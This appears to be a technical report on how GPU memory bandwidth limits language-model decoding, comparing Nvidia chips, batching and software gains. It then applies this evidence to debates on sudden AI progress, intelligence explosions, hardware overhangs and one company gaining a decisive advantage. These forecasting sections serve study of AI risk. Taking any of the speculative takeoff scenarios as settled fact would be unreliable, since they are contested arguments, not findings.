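Real chips run models more slowly than their bandwidth allows, and the shortfall is larger on chips with more bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) measured single-user decoding on four Nvidia GPUs. With the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, the L4 reached 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows, but the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast (own calculation).

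Part of the shortfall comes from the host computer, which must start many small computations for every token. This takes about the same time whatever the GPU, so it takes up a larger share of the total time on a fast one. When Chen recorded the sequence of computations once and replayed it, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. Even then, the H100 reached less than 40% of its limit (own calculation), so there must be other significant overheads. Chen used general-purpose software, and companies that serve models commercially probably get closer to the limit with more heavily tuned programs.

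*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) also reports idle time, on the H200. With ordinary software and answers of about 1,000 tokens, the GPU was running a computation less than half the time. Lowering its clock speed, down to a certain floor, did not reduce token output. Arithmetic speed was therefore not the limit, but faster memory would not have removed the idle gaps either.

Large models need many chips, which have to exchange results for every layer. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) modelled Llama 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, on up to 128 chips with HBM3E. One user would get about 750 tokens a second. With four times the bandwidth, this would rise to between 1,500 and 2,800, or 2 to 3.7 times as many. Faster memory cannot shorten the exchanges between chips, which on 128 chips take about 0.57 of the 1.29 milliseconds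 needed for each token (own calculation).

### Many users at once

Companies serve many users at once because serving one at a time would leave most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights on an A100. Memory bandwidth limits one user to about 145 tokens a second, while the arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000.

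All users share each read of the weights, but each conversation also has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens. The model rereads this cache for each new token. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put its size at 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128,000.

The table takes the same 70 GB model and adds users with 4,000-token conversations until the chip's memory is full.

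| Chip | Limit for one user, weights only (tokens/s) | Users that fit | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 48 | 7 | 42 | 300 |
| H200 | 69 | 52 | 34 | 1,790 |
| B200 | 114 | 90 | 42 | 3,770 |
| Rubin | 274 | 162 | 67 | 10,800 |

*Own calculations at peak bandwidth, with stored context in 16-bit numbers.*

A chip with full memory reads nearly all of it for every token, so each user's speed is roughly bandwidth divided by capacity. Users of a full H200 get fewer tokens a second than users of a full H100, because the H200's capacity grew more than its bandwidth. The H200's total output is still about six times as high, because it has room for many more users. The gap is this large because the model's weights nearly fill the H100, and in practice a company would split the model over several H100s.

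The full H200 uses only about 13% of its peak arithmetic speed. Each extra user adds 140 billion operations per token, which take 0.07 milliseconds at that peak. Reading a stored context of about 1,000 tokens takes the same time. With longer conversations, each extra user adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic never becomes the limit. If the stored contexts were negligible, arithmetic would become the limit at about 200 users (own calculations).

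Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Memory Gap*, observed this memory limit on an H100. Increasing the number of simultaneous requests to the small model OPT-2.7B from 1 to 256 raised output only 34-fold. Attention, the part of the model that reads the stored context, spent more than half its cycles waiting for data, whereas earlier studies had assumed that such plateaus marked the arithmetic limit. The effect is probably weaker in newer models, many of which store much less context per token. Memory also can't have been busy all the time, since running several copies of an even smaller model on the same chip raised total output by 34%.

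Larger models are also far below the balance point. For 32 users, Davies and colleagues calculate an intensity of 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B and 90 for DeepSeek V3. The chip they model balances at about 560 operations per byte (own calculation).

Memory capacity can run out before bandwidth or arithmetic does. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s running a model like DeepSeek V3.2 have room for about 70 requests of 8,000 tokens if each chip keeps a copy of every stored context. If the chips split the contexts instead, about 644 fit.

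### H100 against H200

Comparing the H200 with the H100 is the closest thing to a controlled test, because the two have the same processor but the H200 has 1.43 times the memory bandwidth and 1.76 times the capacity. Nvidia compared them in March 2024 on Llama 2 70B, using the industry benchmark MLPerf. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* compares how many tokens each chip handles at a set speed per user, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The German university test *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) used a version of the H100 with slower memory, and the H200 had twice that version's bandwidth but only 1.5 times its capacity.

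| Test | Task and setting | Bandwidth ratio | Gain from H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Llama 2 70B, both chips at 700 watts | 1.43 | up to 28% |
| Nvidia | Llama 2 70B, H200 at 1,000 watts | 1.43 | 43–45% |
| SemiAnalysis | Llama 3.3 70B, 38 tokens/s for each user | 1.43 | 79% |
| SemiAnalysis | Llama 3.3 70B, 58 tokens/s for each user | 1.43 | 115% |
| *AI Application Benchmarking* | Llama 3 8B, generating text | 2.0 | 10%* |
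| *AI Application Benchmarking* | Llama 3 8B, training | 2.0 | 13%* |
| *AI Application Benchmarking* | ResNet-50 (image recognition), training | 2.0 | 45%* |

*Own calculations from the published speeds at 700 watts.*

The 43% gain in Nvidia's test matches the increase in bandwidth only by coincidence. Raising the H200's power limit, which speeds up the processor without adding bandwidth, contributed 11% to 14%. Nvidia also reports that arithmetic had become the limit on speed in its H200 runs. A fairer figure for the effect of the memory upgrade is therefore 28%, which includes the benefit of greater capacity.

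Nvidia names both benefits but does not measure them separately. Only the H100 needed the model split over several chips to perform well. Another Nvidia result gives a rough idea of how much avoiding the split helps. Engineers removed 37% of the model so that it fitted on a single H100, and throughput rose by 33% on the same hardware, more than the gain from the H200. But the smaller model also needed less arithmetic and fewer memory reads, so avoiding the split probably accounts for only part of the 33%.

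The university test isolates bandwidth better, because Llama 3 8B takes only 16 GB and fits easily on both chips. Doubling the bandwidth raised text generation speed by just 10%. The researchers used the largest stable batch, which makes speed depend less on reading the weights. But with both chips limited to 300 watts, the H200 generated text 15% more slowly than the H100 (own calculation), perhaps because the H200's memory left less power for its processor.

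When each user needs a fixed speed, higher bandwidth alone can raise the number of users a chip serves by more than the increase in bandwidth. The gains SemiAnalysis reports, which exceed the increase in bandwidth, therefore don't prove that the extra memory capacity helped. At 40 tokens a second for each user, a chip has 25 milliseconds per token, in which an H100 can read 84 GB and an H200 120 GB. Reading the model's 70 GB of weights leaves the H100 time to read 14 GB of stored context and the H200 50 GB, enough for 3.6 times as many users (own calculations). Splitting the model over several chips weakens this effect, because each chip then has fewer weights to read.

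### The two A100s

The 80 GB A100 has the same processor as the 40 GB version, twice the capacity and 1.31 times the bandwidth. Nvidia's tests show three very different gains:

- On BERT-Large, an older language model that reads text rather than generating it, the 80 GB version was only 2% faster in Nvidia's datasheet (own calculation). The chip processed 256 inputs together, so arithmetic was probably the limit.
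- On a speech-recognition model handling one request at a time, it was 25% faster, which is close to the increase in bandwidth.
- Eight of the larger chips trained a recommendation model nearly 1.5 times as fast as sixteen of the smaller ones, according to Nvidia. That is about three times the speed per chip (own calculation).

Bandwidth can explain only a small part of the last gain. The model's large tables also fit on half as many chips, which cut the traffic between chips.

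Speed can also change when bandwidth stays the same. Nvidia reports that the B300 ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 up to 45% faster than the B200, helped by faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory. But *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compared the chips on 16-bit versions of Llama 3 and found the B200 16% faster with the 8-billion-parameter model and 24% to 27% faster with the 70-billion-parameter one.

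### Decoding inside training

Training increasingly includes decoding. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to problems, a scoring rule grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour the better answers. Zhang and colleagues trained several models this way on mathematics problems and found that writing the answers took 91% to 98% of the total time.

The longest answer in a batch is typically three to five times as long as the shortest. The chip starts by generating many answers at once, but near the end it is working on only a few, so its arithmetic intensity falls towards that of serving a single user. As models learn to write longer answers, the generation phase grows from about 6 times as long as the weight updates to over 20 times as long.

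If bandwidth limited all of the generation time, moving from an H100 to an H200 would speed up this training by 38% to 42% (own calculation). The true gain would be smaller because arithmetic can limit speed early in each batch. The tests also used mostly small models, so generation may take a different share of training time at the leading laboratories. Even so, bandwidth can affect how quickly a company trains a reasoning model as well as how quickly it serves one.

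### Software that reads fewer bytes

Software can have the same effect as a bandwidth step by reducing how much the chip reads for each token, most simply by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples the single-user speed limit, a gain Patel and Singh compare to the whole increase in bandwidth from the A100 to the B200. The actual gain depends on the program. Chen tried three 4-bit methods on the L4, and they made decoding 1.05, 1.38 and 3.59 times as fast.

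Models can also store context in less memory. Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, while the slightly larger Llama 3 8B needs 0.54 GB because groups of its attention units share stored data. DeepSeek's compressed format cuts stored context roughly tenfold compared with the original method. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) describes QServe, a system that stores both weights and context in 4 bits. Its throughput was 1.2 to 1.4 times that of Nvidia's own serving software on Llama 3 8B and 2.4 to 3.5 times on a 72-billion-weight model.

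Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into "experts" and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so generating a token for a single user requires reading only 3% of the expert weights. But tokens from different users need different experts. By Liu's formula, 64 users together need about 87% of the experts, so a server handling many users at once still has to read most of the expert weights.

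Another method is to have a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model then checks together, reading its weights only once. This uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it works best with few users. Zhang and colleagues found that drafting with settings tuned for one user slowed generation in large batches. When they adjusted the amount of drafting to the number of unfinished answers and kept training the small model, reinforcement learning ran 2.35 to 2.72 times as fast overall.

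Such improvements can arrive faster than new hardware. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the throughput of its GB300 system by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of MLPerf, about half a year apart. Flagship bandwidth, at its long-run growth rate up to the B200, takes about three and a half years to grow that much (own calculation). Part of the software gain came from predicting several tokens at once, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs while AMD and Intel*.

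Gains on a new chip probably slow as engineers use up the easy improvements. GB300 throughput rose by a further factor of up to 1.6 in the next round. On the older H100, software raised the speed of Llama 2 70B by a factor of 1.5 in a year, according to Nvidia's *Speed Demon*.

Hardware launches often include software changes, which makes the effect of bandwidth hard to isolate. In figures from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results*, a B200 ran Llama 2 70B 2.5 times as fast as an H200 with 1.67 times the bandwidth (own calculations), but it also used 4-bit numbers. In September 2026, Nvidia's Rubin system delivered up to 3.7 times the throughput of the GB300. Its bandwidth per GPU is 2.4 times as high, so at least a third of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from something other than peak bandwidth (own calculation). Nvidia cannot keep shrinking the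 numbers for long, because halving their size again would leave only two bits per weight.

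## What the record implies for arguments about sudden AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI to improve gradually because the hardware behind it does. As numbered premises, their argument looks like this:

1. The capability of AI depends on the hardware available to train and run it.
2. That hardware improves steadily.
3. Therefore, the capability of AI will not jump.

The conclusion also assumes that software will not jump either and that steady inputs produce steady results. The bandwidth record is evidence only about the hardware claim, while much of the published disagreement is about the other two assumptions. The applications to memory bandwidth below are this report's own inferences unless a source is cited.

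### Who has relied on the argument

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), which summarises a talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, argues that how suddenly AI progresses depends on whether hardware or software limits it. If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing power, and running it will leave little for extra or faster copies. An intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) can then at first go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so they can run many fast copies as soon as they find them. Sandberg calls this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and thinks it could make progress very sudden.

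AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews eleven arguments for a jump around AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) and finds none of them convincing. One of its replies is that if extra hardware brought outsized gains in intelligence, developers would already be using a great deal of it. A jump would then require a sudden opportunity to use more hardware, and AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect one. At its last update in May 2020, the page still listed a planned section on jumps in hardware as forthcoming.

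Hardware is central to Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy model of AI takeoff. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds* assume that the effective compute used in training determines how capable an AI is. Better AI then attracts investment and speeds up hardware research, which leads to still better AI. Progress in this model is continuous but steep. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

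Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also expects continuous progress, but mainly for economic reasons. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already be extremely valuable, so some well-funded competitor will probably build it first. In 2018, he predicted that world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Steady hardware progress supports this view but isn't essential to it. But he thinks a very fast takeoff would be likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then suddenly began to.

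### Who rejects it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disputed Christiano's reasoning in a 2021 discussion between the two. Yudkowsky thinks a small change in a technology can greatly change what it can do. In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. The reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks that AI able to improve itself could cross a similar point. He cites human evolution as a precedent, since fairly small changes from the brains of other apes eventually led to spacecraft.

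The research group Forethought argues that hardware need not limit the speed of AI progress. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI systems could become much more capable on existing chips by finding better network designs and training methods. This could be especially fast because nobody would have to manufacture anything. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* nevertheless considers an extremely sudden change unlikely, because every feedback loop has a built-in delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and chip production probably has the longest delay.

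One can also doubt an intelligence explosion without assuming that hardware improves smoothly. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

### How often other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts investigated 38 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities. According to Grace, five of those 53 were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 were not very remarkable because the trends they departed from were so uncertain.

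AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper bound on how often ordinary technologies jump.

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample, 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These judgements are more subjective, though, because Sempere mostly relied on reading each technology's Wikipedia entry.

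The kind of measure matters a great deal in AI Impacts' data. A "feature" is a desirable characteristic, such as a ship's size, that falls well short of a technology's whole purpose. A "performance" measure, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day, comes closer to that purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
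| Technical feature | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

A chip's memory bandwidth is a feature, while the speed at which it runs a model is closer to performance. Bandwidth therefore belongs to the category more prone to jumps, although some of the data on features spans centuries of ships and buildings, which allowed more time for jumps to occur. The measures in AI Impacts' data that most resemble memory bandwidth are smooth. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, or in two measures that combine the bandwidth and distance of communication links.

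AI Impacts did not include chip memory among the trends it studied. No source found for this report applies the ten-year test to memory bandwidth, so all the accelerator scores are this report's own calculations.

By those scores, the claim that hardware improves steadily is roughly right for the main memory of Nvidia's flagships, none of which was as much as three years ahead of the long trend. Chips that keep the model in SRAM are the exception. Cerebras's first wafer was far past the ten-year threshold in bandwidth, even when compared over equal areas of silicon. But its third wafer was less than four years ahead in the direct speed test. This contrast fits AI Impacts' finding that features jump more often than performance.

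### When a bandwidth step raises output

Suppose an AI system's output is limited by its arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth, whichever allows less. In the invented example below, arithmetic speed grows smoothly by 30% a year, while bandwidth stays flat except in years 2 and 4, when it rises 2.4-fold.

| Year | Arithmetic allows | Bandwidth allows | Actual output | Ratio to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
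| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 | – |
| 1 | 130 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 169 | 192 | 169 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 220 | 192 | 192 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 286 | 461 | 286 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 371 | 461 | 371 | 1.30 |

*Own calculations.*

Output stays flat in year 1 because bandwidth is the limit, so the faster arithmetic goes unused. In year 2, the bandwidth step raises output 2.1-fold, at which point arithmetic becomes the limit. An equally large step in year 4 raises output by only 49% because bandwidth had fallen less far behind arithmetic. The extra bandwidth still helps in year 5, when output can grow with arithmetic although bandwidth is flat again.

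A bandwidth step can therefore add at most the gap between the memory limit and the arithmetic limit. In year 1, 38% of the arithmetic capacity is idle (own calculation: 1 − 80 ÷ 130). This is a small hardware overhang like the one Sandberg describes, except that the obstacle is memory instead of software. Faster memory would create a sudden opportunity to use more hardware, which AI Impacts saw no reason to expect, but the gain would stop once all the arithmetic capacity was in use.

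Real jobs often alternate between two limits, because a model's speed usually depends on arithmetic when it processes a prompt and on memory bandwidth when it generates the answer. If a job spends half its time waiting for memory, 2.4 times the bandwidth cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.4 = 0.71 of what it was. The job then runs 1.4 times as fast, and even unlimited bandwidth would only make it twice as fast.

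### Seven months of growth

Epoch AI treats the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. This total has grown 4.1-fold a year. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B200, and if every AI chip were replaced overnight with one that improved on it by the same ratio, the total would rise by only about seven months of growth at that rate (own calculation).

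In practice, the change to a new memory generation is gradual. Makers sell older and newer chips side by side, and Epoch AI points out that chips go into service some time after they ship. The lead over the trend at any moment is therefore smaller than seven months.

The comparison depends on the boom in chip sales. If makers sold the same number of chips every year, total bandwidth would eventually grow only about as fast as bandwidth per chip. At 30% a year, the same 2.4-fold step would equal 3.3 years of growth (own calculation). A memory generation that arrived after the boom would therefore push total bandwidth much further above its trend than Rubin does.

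AI Impacts' test measures how many years early a change arrives, so even a huge change can also get a small score if the trend is fast. If the world's total capacity grows 4.1-fold a year, doubling it in a single day would put it only six months ahead of the trend, and putting it ten years ahead would take a jump of about 1.3 million-fold (own calculations). A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives the similar example of a secret trillion-dollar AI project, which would have been 10,000 times as large as the projects of the time but slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in the computing power used for AI.

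### How much warning there is

A large jump can still be predictable. Grace describes how the first intercontinental missiles, in the late 1950s, cut the time to send a weapon across an ocean from many hours to under half an hour. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than plane speeds, but rockets could not yet fly far enough. Anyone following both trends could have seen that the record would jump once rockets had the range.

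New memory generations come with similar warning. Companies spent three years developing the HBM4 standard, and JEDEC published it nine months before Nvidia launched Rubin. Nvidia had announced Rubin's planned bandwidth a month before the standard came out. It also announced Rubin Ultra about two years before the planned launch. Patel and colleagues describe growing memory capacity and bandwidth per chip as the common trend across chipmakers' plans.

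These plans let analysts forecast several years ahead. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that the average amount of HBM on each custom AI chip, such as Google's TPUs, will grow almost fivefold by 2028. It also forecasts that HBM3E will make up 56% of the HBM these chips use that year, two years after HBM4 arrives. If so, the newer generation will spread slowly among custom chips.

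The warning is imperfect, because plans change. Over ten months, Nvidia raised Rubin's planned bandwidth from 13 to 22 TB/s, and later cut it. Nvidia also moved into SRAM chips quickly, with only eight months between the Groq licensing deal and full production of Groq 3, although Groq's basic design had been public for years.

People outside the industry may get no useful warning. Another commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* considers the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for judging AI risk. A few specialists may watch a number rise smoothly without knowing what it will lead to, while everyone else is taken by surprise. The commenter asks whether progress in large ships would have seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Public memory standards help forecasters who read them, but governments and companies that aren't paying attention get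 no extra time to respond.

### Smooth inputs and sudden abilities

Gradual progress on one measure can cause a jump in another when a task has a minimum requirement. Grace gives the example of transatlantic travel. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 was about as fast as the record-holding ocean liner of 1909, but it could not fly nearly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes kept getting faster while their range grew. The first plane to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

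AI could have such requirements too. Suppose an application is useless below 100 tokens a second per user and needs a model with 70 GB of weights. It would need 7,000 GB/s of bandwidth, which the B200 has and the H200 doesn't, so it would seem to become possible suddenly. If bandwidth had instead followed the smooth line fitted to Nvidia's flagships, it would have reached 7,000 GB/s only about four months after the B200's announcement (own calculation). The change would still have been sudden because the requirement causes it, and the uneven growth of bandwidth only shifts its date.

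If flagship bandwidth stays within about three years of its trend, steps in bandwidth can bring forward or delay an ability of this kind by about three years at most. This limit on timing doesn't limit how large the resulting change in ability could be, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies even if bandwidth grows perfectly smoothly.

AI Impacts counters that if guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one that fast. Bullet speed might jump, but the value a buyer gets for each dollar would rise much less. Nvidia's switch to HBM in 2016 fits this pattern, since higher prices offset most of the gain in bandwidth.

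AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that people know about the threshold in advance. Chipmakers can aim for a known number of tokens per second, but nobody can direct investment towards an unexpected ability.

### A cheap new kind of memory

A new kind of memory could speed up AI chips far more than another generation of HBM. In the example from *Human-Less LLM Serving*, the arithmetic units of an A100 serving a single user could handle about 70 times as many tokens as its memory bandwidth allows. Fast enough memory could therefore make the same model run about 70 times faster on the same processor design. At the long-run growth rate of Nvidia's flagship chips, bandwidth would take about 15 years to increase that much (own calculations).

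SRAM chips already show that such an increase in bandwidth is physically possible, but they cost roughly a hundred times as much as HBM, or more, per gigabyte. Other limits would also reduce the gain, as in the two-input example. In Chen's tests, such limits already kept the H100 far below the speed its bandwidth allows. Companies that serve many users at once leave less arithmetic capacity idle, so they would gain less.

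Christiano's economic argument gives some reason to doubt that a cheap replacement for HBM will appear suddenly. Chip designers spent roughly $30 billion on HBM in 2025 (own calculation from Epoch AI's estimates). Anyone who could supply much faster memory at the same price would make a fortune, so many companies are probably looking for it, and their partial successes should reach the market first. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the 2021 discussions between Christiano and Yudkowsky, objected to such arguments because undiscovered facts about physics can surprise people even in a perfectly efficient market.

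New memory would also spread more slowly than new software. A better program can run on millions of existing chips within days. HBM sits in the same package as the processor, so to replace it, factories would have to make new chips and customers would have to buy them. New memory could therefore greatly speed up existing models, but only for a few users at first.

### The speed of a single copy

The seven-month figure is for the combined capacity of all chips. For the speed of a single copy of a model, the relevant trend is bandwidth per chip, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies but can't make one copy twice as fast unless the model splits well across them. On that trend, a 2.4-fold step equals about three years of growth.

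Sandberg argues that this could matter for research because many steps have to happen in order. So 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. Adding copies of an AI would run into the same limit as adding people, but running the copies faster would avoid it, at least for the steps that consist of thinking.

Suppose an AI researcher has to write 10 million tokens, each of which depends on the ones before. This takes 28 hours at 100 tokens a second, roughly the speed Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs achieve for each user of a leading model. It takes a little under 12 hours at 2.4 times that speed, and 42 minutes at 4,000 tokens a second, about what Xie and colleagues expect from Cerebras's newest system (own calculations). At that last speed, a laboratory could go through many rounds of ideas in a day instead of less than one.

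Faster thinking speeds up only part of research. If half of the 28-hour project were spent waiting for experiments to run, thinking 40 times as fast would make the whole project just under twice as fast (own calculation). The benefit would be largest for work that needs few experiments, such as mathematics and some kinds of programming.

This makes SRAM chips the strongest hardware-based challenge to the argument from smooth hardware. Even with optimistic figures, they put a single copy's speed only about 8 to 11 years ahead of the bandwidth trend. But a company could reserve them for its own AI research, where a modest number of very fast copies might be more useful than many slow ones.

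### When one company gets the chips first

Worldwide averages can hide a large advantage for one company. According to AI Impacts, a discontinuity makes it more likely that a single party gains a decisive advantage.

Suppose a company owns a tenth of the world's AI memory bandwidth, or about 17 million TB/s, and its total is growing 2.6-fold a year. If, on top of this growth, Nvidia sold it every Rubin rack from early production, at 1,000 racks a month, then after six months the company would have about 31% more bandwidth than otherwise. That would put it a little over three months ahead of its trend (own calculations).

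That advantage is real but not overwhelming. It is larger than any company is likely to get, because Nvidia has been supplying several cloud companies at once and Google has its own TPUs. The same deliveries would make a far bigger difference to a much smaller company. A company that owned 1% of the world's bandwidth would have about four times as much after six months as it would without them (own calculation), though it would need the money and electricity to run the racks.

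### Shortages and steps down

A severe enough shortage of any one input can hold back the whole system, but a gain in one input soon stops helping because the other inputs become the limit. If arithmetic and bandwidth each allow 200 units of output, halving the bandwidth cuts output to 100, while doubling it adds nothing.

A shortage doesn't remove chips already in use, so it mainly slows the growth of the installed base. Individual products can still get worse, as they would if Nvidia launched one of the smaller versions of Rubin Ultra it has reportedly tested. Companies can partly compensate with software that reads fewer bytes per token.

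The end of a memory shortage could look like a jump. While memory is scarce, researchers keep improving software, and factories can still make more processors. Epoch AI estimates that memory was far closer to its limit in 2025 than processor manufacturing was. If HBM became plentiful, chip shipments could rise quickly until packaging, electricity or money became the limit. A recovery to the old trend would score zero under AI Impacts' method, but it would still surprise a forecaster who had taken the years of shortage as the new normal.
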